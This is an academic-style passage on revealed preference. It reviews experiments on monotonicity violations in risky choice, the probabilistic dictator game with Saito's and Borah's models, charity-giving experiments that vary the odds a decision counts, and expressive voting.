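### How often people choose a worse option

Williams compared violation rates across several tasks that the same 140 students had done. In some, the students spread a budget along a line on the screen. In others, they used sliders to spend a jar of cash on securities, and one version let them keep some of the cash. They also completed a standard list of six choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, in which the odds improve from row to row. Someone who switches to the riskier gamble and later switches back has picked a worse set of answers than they could have. Half of the students also saw these lists drawn as dots on budget lines.

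| Task | Opportunities | Violations | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget line | 1,960 | 13% | 39% |
| Jar, cash can be kept | 1,278 | 10% | 39% |
| Jar, no cash kept | 1,247 | 11% | 39% |
| List of six choices | 280 | 8% | 90% |
| List drawn as dots | 140 | 15% | 90% |

Most violations on the budget line were small, and Williams attributes them to students clicking slightly away from the point they wanted. About 1% of choices in the budget and jar tasks were major violations. Students differed a lot, with 14% making no violations and one making 16 in 38 opportunities.

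These figures are compatible with the low scores in the three-state experiment, since someone who usually chooses well can still get a low score from a few costly choices. But the figures are far below the 68% for Birnbaum's pair. How often people violate monotonicity with money depends heavily on how easily they can see which option is better.

### Mistake or preference

The obvious explanation is that people who pick the worse gamble are making a mistake. Nobody chose the worse box of marbles when the colours lined up. Tversky and Kahneman also report that people are very surprised to learn that their two reasonable-looking decisions combine into a worse gamble. In earlier work by Birnbaum, about 70% of high school graduates chose the worse gamble, compared with 60% of people with bachelor's degrees and 50% of those with PhDs.

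Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested whether people know what they are giving up. They asked 395 people which of two gambles they preferred and which was more likely to yield a better outcome. Nearly everyone gave the same answer to both questions, including those who preferred the worse gamble. This suggests that those people wrongly believed their gamble was more likely to yield a better outcome, but the second question may not have measured beliefs well. On another pair, where the gamble with the lower average payout was more likely to give the better prize, only about half answered that question correctly. Some people may have named the gamble they liked instead.

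Training had less effect than we would expect if the violations were mistakes. During training, people switched at least six times between the merged display and the one with matching tickets, then chose again. In one group, the share picking the worse gamble fell only from 70% to 59%, while it stayed at about 66% in a group without training. Few people said they were indifferent when given that option, and answers to repeated questions showed that random slips couldn't explain most of the violations.

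Still, a persistent choice isn't necessarily a preference. Tversky and Kahneman compare the marble problem to an optical illusion in which the shorter of two lines looks longer, and such illusions often survive an explanation. Anyone who thinks the choice reveals a preference also has to explain why so few people choose the worse gamble once someone lines up the tickets. The prizes and odds are the same in both displays. A person who really wanted the worse gamble in one and the better gamble in the other would therefore have to care about the display itself, and it is hard to see why she would when she gets only the cash.

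### Complexity as an explanation

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) applies the mistake explanation to much more than dominance. He showed people 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and asked how much the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they would get the average of all the boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. People can only lose money by valuing the mirror at any other amount.

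People undervalued the mirrors of likely gains and overvalued those of unlikely gains, about as strongly as they did with the lotteries. The mirrors involve no probabilities, so probability weighting, economists' usual explanation for this pattern, can't explain it there. The people who misjudged the mirrors most also showed the pattern most strongly with the lotteries. Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of adding up the value of something complicated, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as a taste for or against risk.

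If he is right, even choices that respect monotonicity can be misleading. The person who takes the sure €70, but chooses the €100 when both prizes are unlikely, might be making an arithmetic mistake in one of the two choices.

Critics think that many of Oprea's subjects didn't understand that the mirrors were riskless. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues re-analysed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025). They found that the similarity in how subjects valued mirrors and lotteries came from the 75% who made errors on the comprehension questions. These subjects also violated dominance five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies.

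Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran new experiments with more than 4,000 people. In some they stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and in others they checked whether each person had understood the task. Among people who weren't confused, reluctance to take small risks and the switch between €70-type and €100-type gambles remained strong in the risky tasks but became much weaker in the riskless ones. This is a serious problem for Oprea's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the risky choices were free of mistakes, because a person can understand a gamble and still compare it badly with another.

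Benjamin Enke and co-authors look for mistakes by asking people how confident they are in their decisions. They treat low confidence as a sign of error and link it to choices that change little when the terms of a task change. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often report low confidence for other reasons, such as not knowing whether the gamble will pay off or liking both options about equally. The confidence reports also suggested that people who don't switch between the gambles are making a mistake, whereas comparing risky with riskless tasks suggested that those who do switch are.

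### What the observer should do

If someone chooses the worse gamble by mistake, the observer shouldn't infer that she likes £90 as much as £96. The observer should line up the tickets, ask again, and rely on her answer to the clearer question. Anyone choosing for her should pick the better gamble, since the worse one gives her no better chance of reaching any sum. If she does care about the display, her choice still helps predict what she will do when she sees that display again, but it isn't evidence about how she ranks the prizes.

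When it is unclear whether her choice reflects a mistake or a preference, the observer can point out the dominance and let her revise the choice. A revision would support the mistake explanation. Keeping the choice would be weaker evidence for a preference, because the training experiments show that people often don't take in an explanation.

Violations of independence call for more caution, because neither option is plainly worse. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly dismissing a sound choice is worse than missing a mistake, because observers who dismiss one kind of mistake after another may end up overruling what someone really wants. Dembo and colleagues think policymakers should defer more to people who violate only independence than to those who violate ordering or monotonicity. On present evidence, an adviser should therefore be slow to "correct" someone who prefers the sure €70.

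The reader in the library has an easier task than most of these subjects because she only has to compare the novel with the atlas, and people usually get such side-by-side comparisons right. If someone still chooses against their own ranking when the options are that clear, confusion probably isn't the reason, and the observer should look for something else the person cares about.

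## Whether people meet the condition when others are affected

In a *dictator game*, an experimenter gives one person some money, and she decides how much of it to pass to a stranger who has no say. In the probabilistic version, she chooses the chance that the stranger gets all of the money, and she can't split it. If the prize is $20 and she gives the stranger a 10% chance, she has a 90% chance of keeping the $20 and otherwise gets nothing.

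Borah explains why giving the stranger a 10% chance of the $20 violates monotonicity if the giver would rather have the money herself. Either she gets the $20 or the stranger does. Taking back the 10% chance would only move probability from the outcome she ranks lower to the one she ranks higher, so she should prefer to keep the money for certain. If she would rather the stranger had it, she should give him a 100% chance. Only someone exactly indifferent between the two outcomes can choose a chance in between without violating monotonicity.

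An observer who assumed monotonicity would therefore conclude that she doesn't mind who gets the $20, and might give it to the stranger on her behalf, which would probably annoy her. Confusion is also a less plausible explanation here than with Birnbaum's gambles, because she picks a single number and can see that every chance she gives away is one she loses.

### How many people share their chances

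Brock, Lange and Ozbay ran this game and several variants with students at the University of Maryland (*Dictating the Risk*, 2012). Each of 76 dictators had 100 tokens to divide with a stranger in another room. A token was worth ten cents in some tasks and a 1% chance of winning $10 in others. The dictators did every task, in random order, and the experimenters paid for one task drawn at random.

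| What the dictator gives up | Average tokens given | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Money, which goes to the stranger | 21 | 50% |
| Money, to buy the stranger a chance of $10 | 16 | 49% |
| Money, to buy the stranger a chance of $5 | 15 | 39% |
| Chances in one draw, which only one of them can win | 18 | 57% |
| Chances in separate draws, which both can win | 16 | 54% |

In the fourth task, the probabilistic dictator game, 33 of the 76 dictators (43%) gave the stranger some chance of winning. Twelve gave exactly half, about 15 gave less, and about six gave more. Any who gave away their whole chance may simply have wanted the stranger to win. So between 36% and 43% of the dictators violated monotonicity, unless some were exactly indifferent about who won.

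The dictators can't have done it to impress the recipients, who learned only what they had earned, not which task had paid them or what the dictator had chosen. A recipient who got nothing couldn't tell whether the cause was a stingy dictator or bad luck.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, independently ran the same kind of game and also found that a substantial fraction of people shared their chances when only one player could win. People shared less than when the two players had separate draws. This makes sense if people care partly about final results. With separate draws both players can win, so even someone who looks only at results has a reason to share, whereas with a single draw she can help the stranger only by hurting herself.

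The amounts people gave also help explain why they gave. In *Social decisions under risk. Evidence from the probabilistic dictator game* (2008), an earlier working paper on this game, people who shared rarely equalised the two players' expected winnings. They shared more when the stranger's prize was larger than their own.

### Fairness in sharing chances

One explanation is ex ante fairness. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that if a society and its members all follow expected utility, and the society respects its members' unanimous preferences, it must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case in which two people have equal claims to a good that only one can have. On Harsanyi's view, if giving it to either person would be equally good, tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better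 because it gives both a chance.

Diamond's case resembles the case of the mother with one toy and two children. In both, the person deciding doesn't mind who wins, so preferring the coin toss violates only the weak axiom from the invariance theorem. The dictator does mind, because she is one of the two people who could win. When she gives away a chance of winning, her concern for fairness must outweigh her wish to win. She also violates the strict axiom, which the inference from choices to preferences depends on.

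Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, describes a man who finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and has a brother who is also a fan. He can go secretly and feel guilty, or he can suggest a coin toss, which gives them equal chances but leaves him envious if he loses. Saito's model combines both concerns:

W(p) = ρ × w(average payoffs) + (1 − ρ) × average of w(payoffs)

Here *w* is Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 measure of how much someone likes a division of money. It equals the person's own payoff, minus α for each dollar by which the other person is ahead, or minus β for each dollar by which the other is behind. The first term of Saito's formula applies *w* to the players' expected payoffs, so it measures the fairness of the chances. The second term applies *w* to each possible result and then averages, so it measures the fairness of the results. The parameter ρ sets the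 weight on chances.

Suppose a dictator has α = 0.2, β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8. Then *w* is 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 if she keeps the $20, and 0 − 0.2 × 20 = −4 if the stranger gets it. She prefers to have the money herself, but she still gives the stranger some of her chances of getting it.

| Stranger's chance | Fairness of chances | Fairness of results | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.00 |
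| 10% | 8.4 | 6.8 | 8.08 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.40 |
| 100% | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.00 |

*Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) confirms that choices following Saito's model can violate first-order stochastic dominance. But in the model, each percentage point of chance a dictator gives away changes her utility by the same amount until the chances are equal. Her best choice is therefore to offer either nothing or a fair coin toss, never a 10% chance. That fits the twelve dictators in Maryland who gave exactly half, but not the 15 or so who gave less. A version of the model in which each extra expected dollar matters less than the last could allow for smaller chances.

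Brock and colleagues conclude that concern for results alone can't explain their data, since it would lead a dictator who prefers to win to give nothing in the fourth task. They also conclude that concern for average payoffs alone can't explain the data, because dictators gave less when the stranger's payment became risky, even though each token still raised his average payoff by the same amount. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also called *Dictating the Risk*, dispute the second conclusion. They argue that giving didn't differ significantly between the most relevant tasks, that the conclusion assumes people are risk-neutral, and that the tasks differed in how much they disclosed about the dictators. These objections don't affect the first conclusion, which is the one that matters for monotonicity.

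### Giving a chance in order to see oneself as moral

Borah has a different explanation, an *expressive motive*, which is a reason to choose an act for what it is or says, apart from its effects. On his account, a dictator who gives the stranger a small chance can think of herself as having done something decent, even if she wins. He values a lottery *p* as follows:

W(p) = sum over outcomes x of p(x){u(x) + v(x) + s[V(p) − v(x)]}

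- *u*(*x*) is how good outcome *x* is for her from a selfish point of view.
- *v*(*x*) is how good it is from a moral point of view, which for Borah means how good it is for other people. The sum *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) gives her overall ranking of outcomes.
- *V*(*p*) is the moral value of the lottery she chose, looked at as a whole.
- *V*(*p*) − *v*(*x*) compares what she chose with what happened. If she wins the money, the result is morally worse than her choice, and she gives herself some credit for having offered a chance. If the stranger wins, the result is morally better than her choice, and she takes some credit away.
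- *s*, between 0 and 1, is how much this comparison matters to her.
- *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x*, which she uses to average everything in the curly brackets.

If *V*(*p*) were the ordinary average of *v*, the credits and deductions would cancel, and she would maximise expected utility. Borah therefore assumes that she weights probabilities when she judges the morality of her choice, but not when she judges results. Giving someone a small chance feels much better than giving him none, so she treats the small chance as if it were larger.

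For example, suppose keeping the $20 has a selfish value of 1.2 and a moral value of 0, and the stranger's getting it has a selfish value of 0 and a moral value of 1. Keeping the money is then worth 1.2 overall and giving it away is worth 1, so she prefers to keep it. Suppose also that *s* is 0.75 and that she treats a probability *q* as exp(−0.6(−ln *q*)^0.65), a formula from a family that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. A 7% chance then counts as 32%. If she gives the stranger a chance *q* of getting the money, the comparison terms add up to 0.75 times the difference between the weighted chance and *q*.

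| Stranger's chance | Value of results | Expressive term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.200 | 0 | 1.200 |
| 1% | 1.198 | 0.141 | 1.339 |
| 7% | 1.186 | 0.189 | 1.375 |
| 50% | 1.100 | 0.092 | 1.192 |
| 99% | 1.002 | −0.015 | 0.987 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Her best choice is to give the stranger about a 7% chance. Most of the benefit comes from the first percentage point, for which she gives up almost nothing. She would turn down a fair coin toss, unlike the person in the example of Saito's model. The 7% depends on the weighting, and replacing 0.6 with 1 in the formula lowers it to about 4%.

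An experiment based on the last two rows of the table could tell the models apart. Suppose someone must choose between giving the stranger the $20 for certain and giving him a 99% chance of it while keeping a 1% chance for herself. In Saito's model she keeps the 1% chance, because it makes the chances less unequal and might win her the money. In Borah's model she may refuse it, because keeping even a small chance spoils the act of giving. Borah knew of no such experiment when he wrote the paper.

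Some existing evidence supports Borah's model. Dictators in Maryland gave fewer tokens when the tokens bought the stranger a chance of $5 than when they gave him money directly. Saito's model, as set out above, predicts equal gifts in the two tasks. Borah finds parameters for his model that produce gifts of about 20 tokens for money and 15 for a chance, close to the observed averages of 21 and 15. On his account, a dictator who gives a chance can feel moral while giving fewer tokens, because she overweights that chance. But a model with this many free parameters can easily fit two averages.

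Borah's model is less able to explain the people who gave nothing. With the weights and the *s* used above, someone would refuse to give even a 1% chance only if the selfish gap between the outcomes were more than 15 times the moral gap. Yet 43 of the 76 dictators gave no chance. To explain their choices, we have to assume that many people hardly care about the comparison between their choice and its result, or see little moral difference between the outcomes.

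### Changing the chance that a gift counts

The probabilistic dictator game can reveal that someone violates monotonicity, but not why. It also works only when the person controls the odds, so an observer who wants to check a vote or a gift needs a more general test. According to the invariance theorem, a person who satisfies monotonicity and cares only about outcomes makes the same choice however likely it is to be implemented. The observer can therefore vary the probability of implementation, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes.

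Holding everything else fixed takes care, because other people may judge the chooser differently when the odds change. Chen and Schonger discuss an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim in which the recipients sat in the room and knew how likely it was that chance would set their payment, but not whether it had. Dictators became more generous as their decisions became more likely to count. Chen and Schonger attribute this to the audience. Someone who cares only about consequences can respond this way if her reputation is one of the consequences she cares about.

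In their own laboratory experiment in Zurich, Chen and Schonger tried to ensure that nobody else would read a decision that wasn't carried out. If the experimenters had read every decision, even one that moved no money could have affected what they thought of the participant or contributed to their research. The experimenters gave most participants 20 Swiss francs and asked how much each wanted to donate to Doctors Without Borders. Each participant wrote down an amount and sealed it in an envelope. A public spin of a wheel then determined whether the experimenters would open the envelope and carry out the decision, or shred it unread. Participants had watched a demonstration beforehand and seen the inside of the shredding bin.

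Each participant faced only one probability that their choice would be implemented, either 15/16 or 3/16. If they had seen both, they might have guessed that they were supposed to give more in one case than in the other. Chen and Schonger also varied the default payment, which is what the charity received if the envelope went into the shredder. The default was nothing for half of the participants and the whole sum for the other half.

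People gave 25% of their money on average when the decision was very likely to count, and 38% when it probably wouldn't. The four groups gave as follows.

| Default payment to the charity | Decision counts with probability 15/16 | Decision counts with probability 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 40% |
| Everything | 20% | 34% |

The evidence is weak because shredding the decisions destroyed the data. Only 71 of the 264 participants had their envelopes opened, an average of fewer than 20 per group. The wheel picked them at random, so the missing data shouldn't bias the comparison, but the small groups make the averages unreliable. The effect of the odds on the average gift is significant only at the 10% level, though comparing medians gives a somewhat stronger result (p = 0.04).

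If the effect is real, a mixture of motives can explain it. When the decision counts with probability 15/16, promising another franc costs a donor 94 centimes on average. At 3/16, it costs her about 19. If she also values the act of giving, equally whether or not anyone opens the envelope, she gets the same satisfaction for much less money. The resident who votes for the shelter is in the same situation. Chen and Schonger call such motives deontological, meaning that they concern duty rather than consequences. They note that if the value of the act depends on the donor's own payoff, the gift could instead fall as the odds fall.

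### Using the default payment to test for fairness

A donor who cares about ex ante fairness might also change her gift with the probability that her decision counts. Suppose she wants the charity to get 5 francs on average. If the default is nothing, she should promise about 5.3 francs when that probability is 15/16. At 3/16 she should promise all 20 francs, since even that would give the charity less than 4 on average. If the default is all 20 francs, she should instead promise less when her decision is less likely to count: 4 francs at 15/16, and nothing at 3/16, where the default alone gives the charity more than 16 francs on average.

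So lowering the odds should make her give more under one default and less under the other. In Zurich, people gave more when the odds were lower under both defaults, and Chen and Schonger therefore reject this kind of fairness as the explanation.

The default payment still seems to have affected giving. People gave less when the charity would otherwise get everything, and the two groups' medians differ significantly (p = 0.01). Monotonicity rules out this effect, as it does an effect of the odds, because the default is the same whatever amount the donor writes down. A duty to give a certain amount doesn't explain the effect either. Some concern for the charity's expected income could, but then the default should have mattered much more at 3/16, when the charity was likely to receive it, and it mattered about equally at both odds.

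Borah's model fits this experiment better than a simple duty does. If we assume that the selfish value depends on the donor's money and the moral value on the charity's, his formula, with the same weighting and *s* as before, correctly predicts the order of giving across the four groups (40%, 34%, 28%, 20%). When the default is nothing, a donor overweights the small chance that her gift will help. When the default is everything, an otherwise certain donation carries a small chance of a lower payment, which she also overweights, but less. The groups are so small that the match could easily be luck.

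### A larger test without a shredder

Chen and Schonger also ran the experiment online, where they could recruit more people and use lower probabilities. They gave 902 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform 50 cents each to divide with the Red Cross. Each worker's decision counted with a probability of 100%, 66%, 33%, 5% or 1%. The workers had to transcribe three paragraphs before learning their probability, so that few would drop out afterwards.

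People gave 18% of the money (9 cents) when their decision was certain to count and 27% (about 13.5 cents) when it had a 1% chance of counting. The average gift rose at each step as the probability fell. In a linear fit to all the data, gifts are 7 percentage points lower at the highest probability than at the lowest, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. The probability explains less than 1% of the variation in gifts, so it matters far less than differences in generosity between people.

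This time the default payment was nothing, 10 cents, all 50 cents, or an amount the workers didn't know. Under all four defaults, gifts fell by 5 to 8 percentage points when the odds were higher. None of these effects is significant alone, but their consistent direction is more evidence against the idea that donors target the charity's expected income. Average gifts hardly differed between defaults of nothing and all 50 cents, so the gap in Zurich may have been due to chance.

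Online, however, the experimenters saw every decision, including those they didn't carry out. Chen and Schonger suggest that a wish to please the experimenter would make gifts vary less with the odds, but it could just as well make them vary more. A worker can look generous whenever the experimenter reads her answer, but she gives up money only if the decision is carried out. When the chance of that is 1%, looking generous costs her almost nothing on average, so she would give more than at higher odds. She would do this even if she cared only about consequences, including the experimenter's opinion of her. The shredder rules out this explanation in Zurich, but the sample there is small, and nothing rules it out in the larger online sample.

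Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests the same. Chen and Schonger cite a study by Theodore Bergstrom and co-authors about signing up as a bone marrow donor, which commits people to little unless a patient matches. Members of ethnic groups whose donors are more likely to be called on were less likely to sign up. But these groups may differ in other ways, and anyone who signs up can still back out.

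Studies of how to pay participants also test the condition, with mixed results. In *Shall we pay all*, dictators behaved very similarly whether the experimenters paid everyone or only a fraction, such as one person in ten. If lower odds of payment make people more generous, those with a one-in-ten chance should have given more. But an effect of the size found online would be easy to miss, since 902 people were only just enough to detect it clearly. Far fewer dictators were selfish when no one was paid, but that doesn't violate monotonicity, because at a probability of zero every gift leads to the same outcome. *On the Validity of Probabilistic (and Cost-Saving) Incentives in Dictator Games*, however, found that partial payment distorts the expected links between people's gifts and other measures of how prosocial they are.

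### Using response times to test for thinking costs

People might also give more at low odds to save themselves the effort of thinking. Suppose a donor would give 10% if she thought it through, but her rule of thumb is to split money equally. Working out what she wants is worth the effort when her decision will almost certainly count, but when it has only a 1% chance of counting, she follows the rule and chooses half. Her gift then rises as the odds fall, even though she cares only about the money, the charity and her own effort.

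If this is what happens, people should decide faster when their decision is less likely to count. In Zurich, they took about the same time at both probabilities, and those who took longer didn't give less. Online, Chen and Schonger could time only the whole session, including the transcription. The only group that differed was the one whose decisions were certain to count, and it was faster, not slower as predicted. Chen and Schonger also used age, religion, nationality and other characteristics to predict who would respond most to the odds, and those people weren't faster when the odds were low.

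These results make the effort of thinking an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. They don't rule it out, because someone can spend a minute on a decision without thinking hard, and the online times include a lot of typing.

### When the choice stays the same

A donor who gives the same amount at any odds may be following a strict rule, like the reader who thinks it her duty to ask for the atlas. Immanuel Kant thought you must not lie, whatever the consequences, even to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. On this view, it makes no difference how likely the murderer is to act on your answer.

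Mixed motives can also go unnoticed. If a donor thinks she ought to give exactly what she would like the charity to have, both motives lead her to give the same amount at any odds. And if someone can only say yes or no, the probability at which her answer changes may be outside the range the observer tested. The resident in the referendum changes her vote at a probability of 1 in 500, so an observer who tested only 1 in 100 and 1 in 2 would see her vote against the tax both times and think her consistent.

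To find a strict rule-follower, the observer has to change the outcomes as well as their odds. For example, a sponsor could offer to triple every donation, or the observer could replace the charity with one the donor thinks is useless. If she gives a tenth of her money in every case, she is probably following a rule, and the observer can learn little from her gift about how much she wants the charity to have. If her gift changes with what it achieves but not with the odds, the observer has much better reason to read it as a preference about outcomes.

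When the gift does change with the odds, the decision that is certain to count is the better guide to what the donor wants to happen, as it was with the resident's vote. But the workers who gave 18% when their decision was certain to count may still have given part of it for the sake of giving. If duty leads them to give more, and the value of doing their duty simply adds to the value of the outcome, then 18% is the most they would want the Red Cross to receive if someone else divided the money for them.

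## What a vote shows about the voter's preference

A referendum with two options works like the library's draw, with the other voters in place of the die. If the resident respects monotonicity and cares only about whether the tax passes, her ballot reveals which result she prefers, as long as her vote has a nonzero chance of deciding the result. This chance is her *pivot probability*. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that one vote in the 2008 US presidential election had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it.

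When French voters in some overseas territories could see exit polls from the mainland before voting in a presidential election, they had practically no chance of deciding the result. Turnout fell by about 11%, but many people still voted. Unless they distrusted the polls or cared about the margin, they had some reason to vote besides the result, and that reason may have affected which candidate they chose.

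### A reward for the vote itself

Feddersen and colleagues built a model of how such a reason affects both votes and turnout. In the version they tested, *n* people can vote for A or B, or abstain. One of the *n* is then drawn at random. If she voted, her choice wins, and if she abstained, a fair coin decides. Everyone's pivot probability is therefore 1/*n*. Four amounts, all in the same units as her earnings, describe a voter:

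- *x* is how much more she earns if B wins.
- *δ* is how much she values a win for A because it is better for others, regardless of how she voted.
- *d* is how much she values the act of voting for A, regardless of who wins.
- *c* is what it costs her to vote.

A win for B is worth *x* − *δ* to her overall. Suppose this is positive, so that she prefers B. If she votes for A instead of B, she loses (*x* − *δ*)/*n* on average and gains *d*. So if she votes at all, she chooses A when

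*d* ≥ (*x* − *δ*)/*n*.

She compares each ballot with staying at home. Had she abstained, the coin would have picked B half the time anyway, so a vote for B gains her only half of (*x* − *δ*)/*n*, and a vote for A loses her the same amount. She abstains when neither vote is worth its cost:

(*x* − *δ*)/(2*n*) < *c* and *d* − (*x* − *δ*)/(2*n*) < *c*.

For example, suppose she earns 1 if A wins and 1.25 if B wins, so *x* is 0.25. She puts no value on A's benefits to others (*δ* = 0), but voting for A is worth 0.12 to her, and going to vote costs 0.10. The table gives the value of each vote compared with abstaining.

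| People who can vote | Vote for B | Vote for A | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | −0.105 | Votes for B |
| 2 | −0.038 | −0.043 | Abstains |
| 6 | −0.079 | −0.001 | Abstains |
| 7 | −0.082 | 0.002 | Votes for A |
| 100 | −0.099 | 0.019 | Votes for A |

She always wants B to win, but she votes for B only when she decides alone, abstains when *n* is between 2 and 6, and votes for A when *n* is 7 or more. Her abstentions are consistent with monotonicity because voting takes effort whoever wins, but her votes for A violate it, since voting for B would take the same effort and make B more likely to win. If voting took no effort, she would already switch to A at *n* = 3.

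Votes for B are easier to interpret. Nobody in the model gets a reward for voting for B, so anyone who votes for it wants it to win. If someone votes for B when 1,000 people can vote, a win for B must be worth at least 2,000 times her cost of voting, and at least 1,000 times what she would get from voting for A. A vote for A shows only that she doesn't prefer B by more than *n* times *d*. But the observer has to know which option people get a reward for choosing, and this can differ between people. One resident may enjoy standing up for the homeless, while her neighbour enjoys protesting against taxes.

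The observer also needs to know the voter's beliefs about the odds to judge how strongly she feels. Duffy and Tavits, in *Beliefs and voting decisions* (2008), found that many people in their voting experiment kept substantially overestimating the chance that their vote would be decisive, even with experience. Suppose a voter thinks this chance is 1 in 10 when it is really 1 in 1,000. If she votes for B, an observer who uses the real odds will think she wants B a hundred times more than her vote implies.

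Large electorates can favour A even if nobody switches from B to A. Someone with the same *x* and *c* who gets no reward from voting for A votes for B as the only voter but abstains in any larger group. As *n* grows, those who get a large reward from voting for A therefore make up more of the turnout. An observer who counted only the ballots could mistake this for a change in what people want.

### Testing the model

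Feddersen and colleagues tested the model with 104 students in six sessions. Option A gave everyone moderate payoffs that were more equal than B's, with a larger total and a better result for the worst-off. Only people who would earn more under B could vote. The experimenters varied the number of voters so that the pivot probability ranged from 9% to 100%.

When a vote was less likely to decide the outcome, people were more likely to vote for A and less likely to vote for B. Votes for B fell by more than votes for A rose, so more people abstained, as the model predicts. According to Borah, the groups also ended up with A more often when more people could vote. Still, fewer than half of those who voted chose A.

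Feddersen and colleagues say only that this evidence is consistent with a moral bias in large elections. Mistakes could produce a similar pattern. As a vote becomes less likely to decide the outcome, the voter has less reason to think carefully, and careless voters will split about evenly between A and B. If most people vote for B when the chance of deciding is high, carelessness raises A's share as that chance falls, even if no one has a moral motive.

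Shayo and Harel (2012), in *Non-consequentialist voting*, designed a test for such mistakes. Their 360 participants voted in groups of six on how to divide $50 among four of them, while the other two were observers with no money at stake. The experimenters again drew one person's vote to decide, but gave people different chances of being drawn. People could vote for an equal division, an unequal division, or a third option that paid the person deciding the same as one of the first two but paid the others less. Hardly anyone has a reason to want the third option, so votes for it indicate how often people choose carelessly.

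Of the people with money at stake, 29% voted for the equal division when their chance of deciding the outcome was 24%, and 40% did when it was 0.01%. This difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among observers, who gave up nothing by voting for the equal division, support for it was between 75% and 100% and didn't depend on the chance of deciding. Shayo and Harel conclude that at least 12.5% of their participants cared how they voted, apart from the result.

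If lowering the odds only moves people towards voting for equality, 11 of every 40 equal votes at the lowest odds came from people who would have voted differently at 24%. An observer who read each of those 40 votes as a preference for equality would be wrong about more than a quarter of them. The share misread could be higher, because some people may value casting a fair vote enough to do so even at 24%.

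### Votes that people count together

Drawing one voter lets experimenters control the odds, but it turns the election into a series of individual decisions. In an ordinary majority vote, people have to guess whether their vote will matter. In *Voting when money and morals conflict*, Tyran (2004) gave 220 students about $10 each and had them vote on donating the money to charity. If the proposal passed, everyone had to donate in one version, while only those who had voted for it had to in another. He varied the share of votes needed to pass from 1% to 99% and asked people how they expected others to vote.

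If people vote for the donation because their vote is unlikely to cost them money, they should be more willing to vote for it when they expect a clear result either way. Tyran found no support for this. Instead, people were more likely to vote for the donation when they expected more support for it, which economists call *bandwagon voting*. An early version of the paper, *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, suggests that expectations change how much people enjoy an expressive vote, not how much it costs them. People may also assume that others share their views, in which case their vote explains their expectation rather than the reverse.

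A later experiment by Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert helps with that problem because it varied what 418 people were told about support in earlier referendums. According to Tyran and Wagner, people were more likely to vote for a donation when the charity was popular with others, when they thought the charity was important, and when they thought their own vote was less likely to be decisive. Any of these motives can lead to the same vote, but only the charity's perceived importance concerns what the donation achieves.

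Among 459 people in groups of nine, Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad found no effect of the odds that a person's choice would decide the outcome. Each person received $5, $10 or $15, and the group either kept these amounts or divided the total equally. Some groups took a majority vote, while in others one person decided and the rest gave hypothetical answers. People chose in much the same way in all three roles, and almost half of all choices were for equal division. Hypothetical answers can't violate monotonicity because they don't affect the outcome, so the more informative result is that people in majority votes chose much like those who decided alone.

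Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, ran majority votes with between 6 and 600 people who weren't students. In some elections, one type of voter earned 19 Danish kroner if their own party won and 15 if the other party won. The second type earned only 5 if the first type's party won, but 15 or 19 if their own did, so the ethical choice for the first type was to vote for the other party. In a baseline election, each type earned 15 if their own party won and 5 if the other did. This let Morton and Tyran measure how often people voted for the worse-paying party when it had no such moral appeal.

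Between 9% and 15% of those who would earn more from the selfish option voted for the ethical one, and the share didn't grow with the size of the electorate. Bandwagon voting partly cancelled the effect of these ethical votes. Among people who favoured the ethical party but were in the minority, 10% to 15% voted for the majority's favourite.

This is strong evidence against moral voting growing steadily with electorate size, because the chance of being pivotal varied so much. When two thirds of voters favoured one party, a majority voter's chance fell from about 42% in a group of 6 to about one in a trillion in a group of 300. It is weaker evidence against expressive motives altogether. Voting cost the same for either party, so voting for the ethical party instead of their own could reduce people's earnings by at most 4 kroner, about 80 cents. Anyone who valued an ethical vote at more than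 that would choose it over a selfish one in a group of any size, if they voted at all.

Tyran and Wagner count nine experiments on whether people vote more expressively when their vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Two clearly support the idea, three give weak support and four give none. They give small and large studies equal weight, and the studies differ in more than the odds of casting a deciding vote.

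Responsibility is one such difference. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to do something immoral. People voted for it more often when it needed more votes to pass, even when their own vote was decisive, apparently because they could share the guilt. If larger electorates have the same effect, people in them may feel freer to vote selfishly. But they also risk less by voting expressively, because a single vote is less likely to decide the result, so the two effects could cancel out.

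Researchers can also try to change the expressive motive directly. Before a real Swiss vote on animal welfare, Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2024, *Self-signaling in voting*) told some voters about evidence that "good-hearted people tend to be good to animals". Those voters more often reported having voted for the initiative, as we would expect if they wanted to see themselves as good-hearted. But they also agreed more with the arguments for it, so some of them may have come to want it to pass.

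The evidence suggests that some people vote against their preferred result when their vote is unlikely to decide the outcome, but this is far from universal, so an observer shouldn't correct every ballot for a moral bias. In a close vote where one option has obvious moral appeal, though, even the difference Shayo and Harel found would be enough to reverse the majority.

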